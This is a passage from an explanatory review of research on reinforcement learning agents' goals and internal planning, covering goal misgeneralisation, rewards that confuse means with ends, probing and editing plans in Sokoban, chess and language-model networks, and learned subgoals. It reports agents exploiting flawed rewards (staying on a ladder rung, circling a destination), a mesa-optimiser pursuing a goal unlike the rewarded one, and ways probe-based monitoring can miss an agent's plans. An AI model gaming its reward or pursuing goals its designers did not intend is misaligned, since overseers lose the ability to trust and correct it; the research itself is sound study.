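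Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training on the mazes where the agent has the most to gain. They measure this by its *regret* in each maze θ, which is the gap between the best possible return and its own:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

An agent that comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret provably also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the mazes. The proof assumes that the designers can generate mazes that reveal the wrong goal, and that the reward is correct in those mazes.

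In practice, the difficulty is knowing the best possible return. When the researchers calculated it exactly, their most flexible method prevented the error at every nonzero proportion they tried. When they estimated it from the highest score the agent had reached in that maze, the same method did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. An agent that wastes time on keys rarely gets a high score by luck when there are few chests, so its estimated regret is small in the same mazes where training should correct it.

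### Predicting a goal from the history of training

Operators would rather know in advance which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from an agent's training tasks. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1.

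Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They trained another 190 agents with a worthless second object in some of the mazes. They then placed every agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had never been goals, and ran each pair 100 times.

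Training did not determine how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This rules out erratic behaviour, but a fixed habit of approaching certain shapes could be just as consistent.

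Shape usually affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, while black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent favoured that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross favoured crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

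To explain these patterns, Brown and Young simulate training with a small model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It gives an object the value v = φ·Sw. Here φ lists the object's features, w contains ten numbers that change during training, and S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how it confuses one with another. The probability that an agent reaches an object when it is the only one in the maze is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Training on an object changes w until the object's value reaches a fixed level, 1/τ:

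w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

As an example, suppose that the network learns all features equally readily and never confuses them, that every weight starts at 0, and that 1/τ is 1. The weights then come out as follows:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

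In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so red and cross share the remaining 0.5. The weight for diamond does not change.

The full model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and it correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.71 percent of clear cases. Its accuracy fell to 79.03 percent when Brown and Young excluded runs in which an agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 for agents left out of the fitting. Predicting equal odds for every outcome gave an error of 0.368. The model also did well on two-stage agents when it was fitted only to one-stage agents.

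A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training had a much larger error, 0.204, while one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. Knowing everything these agents trained on is therefore important, but knowing the order adds little on average.

The results cover one type of image-processing network, one training algorithm, and one run for each training history. The preference for shape may not carry over even to similar experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour instead of shape, choosing the gem 89 percent of the time. Each goal in Brown and Young's experiments was a single object, and none helped an agent reach another. Early goals persisted in their mazes, so an agent that first learned to fetch keys and later to open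 chests might keep fetching keys, but they did not test this.

### Rewards that pay for the means

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. Designers can also confuse means with ends. In the corridor, an extra reward for entering the key's cell kept the agent from ever opening the chest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a small confusion of this kind can ruin the result.

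Their example has three states: a waiting state with no reward, an intermediate state with a reward of -1 per step, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, where it usually has to wait a long time. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full round then takes 102 steps and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

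Suppose a designer tries to encourage the agent by giving it a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state. Under the new reward, an agent that keeps going round gets about 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5. The agent will therefore stay there for ever, at a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result. Any reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state, less than 1 percent of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

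Marklund and colleagues define the confusion precisely. A designer's reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V* if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*, with β greater than 0 and at most 1

They prove that however small β is, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. They expect problems more generally when an agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in low-reward states that are useful steps.

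Designers can make this mistake without writing a reward by hand. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward to their choices. The method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, so that they compare Σr + V*(final state). If both clips in each pair show a single step from the same state, and enough comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals V* plus a constant. A person may sensibly prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer to a key, but the program then learns to reward getting closer.

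Something similar happened in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 agent trained on a reward learned from people. The reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also cite a simulated bicycle from 1998 that earned reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it. Both cases resemble the three-state example, but the proof covers only that example, and the researchers acknowledge that learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

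An operator who finds an agent hoarding keys can check whether the hoarding raises or lowers the agent's training reward. If it lowers the reward, more varied training mazes may help. If it raises the reward, the designers need to correct the reward first, because further training would only make the agent better at hoarding.

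## A puzzle-playing network whose plans can be read and changed

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. From the network's activity they could read where the agent was going to push each box, and by changing that activity they could send a box along a different route. Langosco and colleagues did not edit the internal activity of their key collectors.

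### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used 8 by 8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent got a reward of +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the board and −0.01 for every step. The designers rewarded some intermediate results, but they did not tell the agent which box should go to which target or by which route.

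These rewards can conflict. Suppose one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns 1 at once, but blocks the corridor and prevents the agent from earning the 10 for finishing. With the discount of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used, 10 points earned forty steps later are still worth almost 3 now. An agent that maximises its return should therefore leave the near target empty until it has pushed the far box onto its target.

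Unlike PlaNet, the agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no built-in part for predicting how the board will change. Its network has three layers, each with a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. The memory carries over between ticks and between moves. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3 percent of boards it had never seen.

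Earlier researchers noticed that networks of this design solve more boards if they have to stand still for a few steps before their first move. Planning would explain this, but so might a complicated set of habits. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its moves. They looked for each of these three processes inside the network.

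### Reading the plan

The researchers first had to guess what form a plan would take. They guessed that the network would plan square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends only on its neighbours. For each square, they defined two concepts: the side from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept's value can be up, down, left, right or never. The true values can be filled in only after the run ends, because they depend on what the agent goes on to do.

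Bush and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict these values from the network's memory. The smallest probe uses only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square, with a separate set of weights for each of the five values. A larger probe uses the numbers for a 3-by-3 patch of squares. As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the board itself.

The agent never returns to most squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). For the answer "up", P is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and R is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. Averaged over the five values, a probe that always answers "never" scores below 0.2. Their scores for the separate values give these averages:

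| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step, 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push, 3-by-3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because it uses only the contents of that square. A baseline that uses a larger patch is a fairer comparison, but probes that read the network's memory still do much better. Widening the patch also helps the baseline far more than it helps those probes, which suggests that the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

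The network's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. The probes beat the baseline only slightly.

### One board, tick by tick

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows and watched routes form. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two met, and several could grow in the same tick. On one board, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target. One of these boxes could not reach any other target, and within a few ticks the arrows led the other box elsewhere.

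In one version of the corridor board described above, the agent stands directly below the near box, and the near target is just above the box. The corridor behind that target is 14 squares long. At the end of the first three ticks, an arrow points up into the box. If the agent has to move at that point, it will follow the arrow, block the corridor and lose the board.

If the researchers make the agent stand still for five steps, the network gets 15 ticks before it has to move. During that time, the agent's planned path grows backward from the far end of the corridor towards the mouth. When the path reaches the near target, the plan contains a conflict, because the agent needs to walk over a square that it was about to fill. The arrows then change to a new plan, in which the agent pushes the near box to the right, out of the way, and walks into the corridor. The agent then solves the board.

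The agent needed more time to plan for longer corridors. It could solve at least half of the boards with a 2-square corridor without extra steps, but needed one, two and three extra steps to do the same for corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares respectively. Each extra step was enough for about four more squares, as one would expect if a search were moving back along the corridor at a roughly steady speed.

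Bush and colleagues also examined the agent once every million steps early in its training. Extra thinking time began to help it solve more boards in the same period that the probes became accurate. Many things improve at once early in training, so this alone would be weak evidence that the arrows cause the benefit.

The researchers hand-designed the boards used in the examples of routes forming to make plans easy to see, and the network behaved oddly on some of them. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. The network also formed routes on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, though it sometimes lost these routes after many steps.

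### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues changed the network's memory of a square by adding a probe's weights for the value they wanted. They tested this on two sets of 200 boards. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long path. In the other, it could push the last box to its target by a short or long route. Without these changes, the agent took the short option. The researchers marked the squares of the short option as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the board the long way. For comparison, they repeated the tests with weights from untrained probes.

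| Success rate (percent) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, untrained probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The untrained probes worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their results varied greatly from one probe to another. When the researchers added only the arrow, without the "never" marks, success fell, especially for the agent's own path. So for the agent's path, closing off the short route seems to matter more than pointing to the long one.

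The result of a further experiment is harder to explain away. Bush and colleagues built 200 of the corridor boards described above, none of which the agent could solve without extra time. They then added a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor, representing the agent's step into it. The network would have reached this part of the plan by itself with more time. With the arrow added, the agent solved boards that it otherwise failed.

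A box's route to a particular target is therefore a subgoal that the network represents and uses to choose its moves. Nobody has shown this for the ramps in hide-and-seek or the keys in the maze. Besides the network that runs three layers three times, Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a network with one layer and nine ticks, in one with nine layers and a single tick, and in an ordinary image-processing network with no memory. In the nine-layer network, however, probes read box routes best at one layer, but changing the routes worked best at another, so a layer where researchers can read a plan accurately may be a poor place to edit it.

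### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another Sokoban network with three layers and three ticks. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and a *channel* is one of those numbers mapped across the whole board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In one of these, high activity on a square means that a box there will go right. Researchers can read these channels directly, without a probe.

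When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of boards the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since wiping a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 percent.

Routes start at boxes and targets, where the network's first weights switch on nearby squares. Other weights then extend each route. In a simplified example, a box is on square 2 of a row, a target is on square 6, and activity spreads one square per round. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. "Push right" comes on at square 2, because a box is there, and at square 5, because a target is just beyond it. One round later it comes on at squares 3 and 4, which completes the route. Completing it would take three rounds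 if activity spread only from the box.

Separate weights extend a route around corners. They are weaker than the weights that extend it straight ahead, so the network tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases it, so another can form. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately.

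In the corridor with the key, value spread back from the chest over many training runs. Something similar happens inside this network before the agent makes a single move. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in the plan channels to a learned estimate of value, because the activity spreads from targets and determines which route the agent takes. But the activity doesn't fade with distance, even though the agent loses reward with every step. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

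They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. Researchers introduced the term in 2019 because they worried that such a system's goals might differ from the ones its designers rewarded. This network's goal does differ, though harmlessly. The agent's usual behaviour would not reveal the difference, because short routes nearly always do connect first.

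Nobody designed the network's two-way search. Most modern planning agents search only forward, since few tasks have obvious places to start a backward search. Sokoban does, and one of the best Sokoban programs that don't use deep learning also searches in both directions. An expert on the game might therefore have guessed that the network would plan this way, but probably not the details that determine which route it chooses.

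### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

Sokoban boards never change unless the agent acts, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Chess is a harder test because the opponent also moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the program's separate search, so any looking ahead had to happen within the network. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. This filter favours positions that require looking ahead, so the results don't mean that the network looks ahead in every position.

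Jenner and colleagues altered a board slightly, ran the network on it, and copied its activity on one square into a run on the original board. The square where a piece would land on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move, had an unusually large effect. Replacing that square's activity in one layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle from a square not directly involved averaged only 0.55.

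They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Deleting one number in that connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92 percent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

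An operator who could read such a plan might still not know what the network will do next. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final move-choosing step to its earlier layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the network played something else. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed look-ahead working much as usual in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

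The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They changed the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 it had missed before and missed 129 it had solved.

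When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on these positions, it put an average of 93.1 percent of the weight on the winning move, so Leela was not being trained to choose the safe move in them. The preference for safety probably helps in most games and carries over to the few positions where it loses, much as collecting every key carried over to mazes with too few chests. Reading the plan correctly would not be enough to predict the move, because later processing in the network can override the plan.

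### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which produces text one token at a time, plans its rhymes in advance or looks for one only at the end of a line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that the discovery went against a common view of these models as sophisticated autocomplete.

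The planned word also influenced the words before it. The model originally wrote "like a" before "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it changed that wording to suit "habit". In another test, the researchers activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line of 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the next line with that word in 70 percent of cases, even when the first line did not rhyme with it.

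It is less clear whether other language models do this. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides such planning into forward planning, in which the model represents the final word early, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words before the final one. It reports evidence of both across 23 openly available models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, choose a rhyme in advance and that changing this choice changes the rhyme they write, but it found little sign of strong backward planning.

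In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line, and more clearly in larger models. They then replaced that activity with activity from a run heading for a different rhyme, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this early information. The other models may look back at the first line when producing the rhyme, which would make the early information a by-product. These studies changed the models in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement.

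### Changing goals, and guessing the right concepts

Bush and colleagues changed the route the agent took to deliver boxes to targets, but not its goal of delivering them. Changing the goal itself would be far more useful to an operator. Researchers attempted this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained a network with about 5 million weights for a billion steps and tried to identify its current goal with linear probes. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's state, because the state often makes it obvious what the agent should do next. Adding the probes' weights to the network's activity did not make the agent pursue other goals.

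The researchers had more success when they edited the network's weights. They trained copies of the agent further on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and transferred the changed weights into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original as good at the task as the retrained copy. They interpret this as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals, since they found no general planner they could direct toward a goal of their choice. The agent may still represent goals in a form that linear probes cannot find.

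A general weakness of the method is that researchers have to guess which concepts a network plans with before they can train a probe to look for them. In Sokoban, the rules suggested good candidates. Bush and colleagues think the method could work on other games. For Breakout, in which a player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they suggest probing for the bricks the agent will remove with its next ten hits. Bush and colleagues also assumed that the network stores its concepts linearly and square by square, which many networks may not do.

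Bush and colleagues also probed an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They first looked for the side from which the agent would next enter each square, as in Sokoban, and found little. After some experimentation, they got better results by limiting the probe to the next 16 steps. Even then, the agent often seemed to be heading for a particular target, such as a power pill or a ghost it could eat, and the number of steps to get there varied. They suspect that they had found only something correlated with the real plan. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the agent had no plan. An operator who uses probes to monitor an agent could miss a plan in the same way, unless there is a way to find subgoals without naming them first.

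## Subgoals inside a model trained only to predict the next action

The Sokoban network had no built-in place to store its subgoals, but researchers have tried for decades to build agents that do. They want agents to reuse skills the way a programmer writes a function once and calls it many times. An agent that has learned to open doors, for example, should be able to open them in any building without working out each movement again. Researchers call this field *hierarchical reinforcement learning* because one level of the agent chooses skills and another carries them out.

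### Options and bottlenecks

Such a skill is usually called an *option*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes an option as having three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows while it runs, and β(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. In the corridor with the key and the chest, "fetch the key" could start in any cell where the agent has no key, always move left, and stop in cell 1. "Open the chest" could start in any cell where the agent has the key, always move right, and stop in cell 5.

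With these two options, value spreads across several steps at once. An agent that chooses between options needs only two runs to give the starting cell its value of 0.590, while the learner in the corridor needed six. The first run gives cell 1 a value of 0.729, because "open the chest" earns a reward of 1 on its fourth step. The second run gives the starting cell a value of 0.9² × 0.729, or 0.590.

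Someone has to supply the options, and for a long time researchers looked for them at *bottlenecks*, the few states an agent must pass through to reach a larger region. For example, if a doorway joins two rooms of ten cells each, 100 of the 190 possible pairs of cells lie in different rooms, and every path between those pairs uses the doorway. A program can count how many shortest paths run through each state and make the states with the highest counts into subgoals. Picking up a key can also be a bottleneck. These methods find subgoals that people would also pick, but most need a map of every state and the moves between them, which is impractical in a large or continuous world.

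### Why learned options collapsed

*Option-critic*, introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), learns each option's policy and stopping rule directly from the reward, without the map. In practice the options often became useless, leaving an ordinary agent with extra machinery. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two ways this happened. Either each option shrank to a single action, or one option never stopped and took over the whole task.

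The reward gives the agent little reason to keep its options. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that single actions are always enough to solve such a task optimally, so options trained only for return tend to disappear. The stopping rule makes this worse. Option-critic adjusts it according to

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′), with the maximum over all options o′

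where Q(s, o) is the value of running option o from state s. This difference can never be positive, so learning can make an option stop sooner but never later. One remedy is a "deliberation cost", a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before it takes over.

Option-critic did have one encouraging result, which was that agents with more options learned to reach a goal faster. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested whether this had anything to do with options lasting several steps. They used a grid of four rooms and compared the learned stopping rule with one that forces every option to stop after each step. They also trained some agents with 10 percent random actions inside the options. These are the average numbers of steps to the goal after training, with a limit of 1,000:

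| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned stopping rule | 962.5 | 821.4 | 377.2 | 117.4 |
| Stop after every step | 963.2 | 822.3 | 384.4 | 122.5 |
| Stop after every step, random actions in training | 36.5 | 45.2 | 55.1 | 85.0 |

The options helped just as much when they lasted only one step. Liu and Jing found that each option commits to the first action that looks good in a state and then stops learning there. Adding options cut the share of states in which all of them were wrong from 59 to 4 percent. Once the agent explored properly, a single option did best. An operator who saw eight options and a rising score might have wrongly concluded that the agent had learned eight skills.

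### Imitating agents whose goals are hidden

In December 2025, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google released *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained a model to imitate other agents, then looked for skills that had already formed inside it.

The agents being imitated had to visit coloured locations in a given order. In one world they moved around a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours and four walls. In the other, they moved a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" around a 4-by-4 grid with four colours by setting the force at each of its eight joints. Stepping on the wrong colour ended the run. The training data recorded what the agents observed and did, but not which colours they were trying to reach.

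Predicting the next move is easier for a model that can work out where the agent is heading. Suppose that red lies to the left and blue to the right, both are equally likely goals, and agents step towards their goal 90 percent of the time. Before the agent moves, the best forecast gives left and right equal odds. After two steps to the left, the probability that it is heading for red is about 99 percent, and the forecast for another step left rises to 89 percent. A good predictor therefore has a use for the subgoal, even though nobody asks for it. (The models also learned to predict the next observation, with a weight that varied between experiments. Some amount of this helped the subgoals to form, and a few models with very little of it failed completely.)

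Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal in the grid world, where a subgoal was one of four pairs of colours. Guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The probes' accuracy was about 30 percent in the early layers and jumped to about 50 percent around the middle of the network. It was limited partly because even a perfect observer could not tell where the agent was going at the start of each leg. The probes became more confident in the right answer as the agent went on.

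### One controller for each subgoal

A model that represents someone else's subgoal need not be able to pursue it. To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and inserted a *controller* between two of its layers. If e is the list of 256 numbers passing from one layer to the next, the controller changes it by the rule

e ← e + Ue

where U is a matrix of learned weights. They trained one matrix for each subgoal, using runs labelled with the true subgoals.

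Multiplying by a matrix makes the push depend on the situation. As a simplified example, suppose one number in e is −1 when red is to the left and +1 when it is to the right, and another number moves the agent left when negative and right when positive. A matrix that adds the first number to the second pushes the agent towards red, whichever side it is on. Adding a fixed direction to the activity, as some of the interventions described earlier do, would push the agent the same way every time.

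The researchers then switched the controllers on in the right order for a new, longer task. The grid task had six subgoals instead of three, and the ant's had four instead of three. In both worlds, no training task had contained any of the changes from one subgoal to the next. The controlled models still succeeded at a high rate without retraining. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from there to the last layer. The nine-layer Sokoban network showed a similar mismatch.

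Part of the skill may lie in the controllers, since each has at least 8,192 weights of its own. But controllers generalised better when the underlying model had trained for longer before it was frozen, so they must also rely on something the model learned.

### Finding the subgoals without labels

Outside such experiments, nobody has a list of correct subgoals to train controllers with. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore added a second network, the *metacontroller*, which has to find them. It describes each controller by a code z of eight numbers and decides at every step whether to keep the current code or replace it:

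zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code and βₜ is a gate between 0 and 1. At 0 the old code stays, and at 1 the new one replaces it. The gate works like an option's stopping rule.

During training, the metacontroller sees each recorded run from beginning to end, because an agent's first steps towards red may look just like its first steps towards green. It learns to propose codes that improve the model's predictions of the agent's actions, but training penalizes codes that differ from random noise. While the gate is closed, the proposed code has no effect, so the metacontroller can propose noise and avoid the penalty. It therefore learns to change the code only when the change improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, which is mostly when the agent turns to a new subgoal.

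The gate learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the subgoal changed, even for the ant, whose movements are continuous. This worked only when the underlying model was frozen. When both networks trained together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the beginning and never again, much like an option that takes over the whole task. The metacontroller also needed cleaner examples of good behaviour than the original model did.

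Kobayashi and colleagues tested the codes by collecting those active when the ant reached a particular colour and using them in other layouts. Switching to such a code at step 30 raised the rate at which the ant reached that colour from 23 to 36 percent. When the change of subgoal had never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 percent. The codes clearly influence where the ant goes, but it still failed to reach the intended colour in most attempts. Better-chosen codes might work better, since these were sampled at random and came from different layouts.

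### Reinforcement learning over codes

Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues trained the system on the new, longer tasks by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. In their method, which they call *internal RL*, a new policy tries out different codes, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the model tries out different individual actions. The gate holds each code until it is time for another, and the frozen model turns the code into movements.

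Ordinary fine-tuning had almost nothing to learn from, because the pretrained model completed a task by chance only about once in a million attempts. It mostly reproduced sequences from its training data, which did not contain the changes of subgoal the task required. Choosing among subgoals makes success much more likely. The grid task requires six subgoals in order, each drawn from four options, so there are 4⁶ (4,096) possible sequences. If every code reliably led to its subgoal, random choices would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts.

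In 30 runs per method, internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds, while ordinary fine-tuning failed to learn within a million episodes. The ant's success rate is relative to that of the expert agents, which completed the test task only 70 percent of the time. CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method, also failed, as did internal RL when the metacontroller was trained together with the model.

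Another failed variant helps to explain the result. When the researchers forced the gate to choose a new code at every step, the agent began with a fairly high success rate but did not improve, so finding an occasional success was not enough. A reward at the end of a run is informative about each choice if there were only six, but with dozens, most of the credit goes to choices that made no difference.

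These experiments are a favourable case for internal RL. The models had only four to eight layers, and the researchers built every task from a short list of subgoals, so the metacontroller had a correct answer to find. Anyone who had read the task list could have predicted the subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setting was so controlled. A language model's training text may not divide so neatly into subgoals, because it contains goals of every size, often overlapping or abandoned halfway.

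### Agents that can reach many goals must model their world

The Google models learned to predict observations partly because their designers trained them to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach enough different goals must have learned to predict its world, whether or not anyone trained it to.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, it can get from any state to any other, and the chances of what happens next do not change over time. Somebody gives the agent a goal, which may consist of up to n subgoals in order, and its policy picks an action without any randomness. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given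 next state. From the policy alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5, n is 100 and the agent is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the estimate is still within about 0.1 of the true value. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of that kind may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

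Researchers can extract the agent's estimate of a probability by giving it goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and observing which one it attempts. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, use a simple version of this method. Suppose that a push opens a stiff door with probability 0.73, and that the agent will get nine pushes. It must aim for the door to open either exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The higher number is more likely whenever 0.73 is greater than (r + 1)/10, so a perfect agent prefers seven openings to either six or eight. From these choices, an observer can conclude that the probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and estimate it at 0.75, without access to the network's internal activity.

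The requirement that the agent do well on every goal is hard to meet. An agent that is 99 percent as likely as the best possible agent to complete each subgoal is less than half as likely to complete 69 in a row. Lu and colleagues prove that any suboptimal policy that looks only at the current state will fall below any fixed standard of this kind if the goals are long enough. Richens and colleagues had already found that, in a small world with 20 states, their method recovers a fairly accurate model on average even from agents that fail some goals completely.

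Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, such as what happens when the agent pushes a particular door. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, the error in the estimate is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In their example with n = 100, this guarantees an error of at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier bound. They also tried the test in a maze of 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops.

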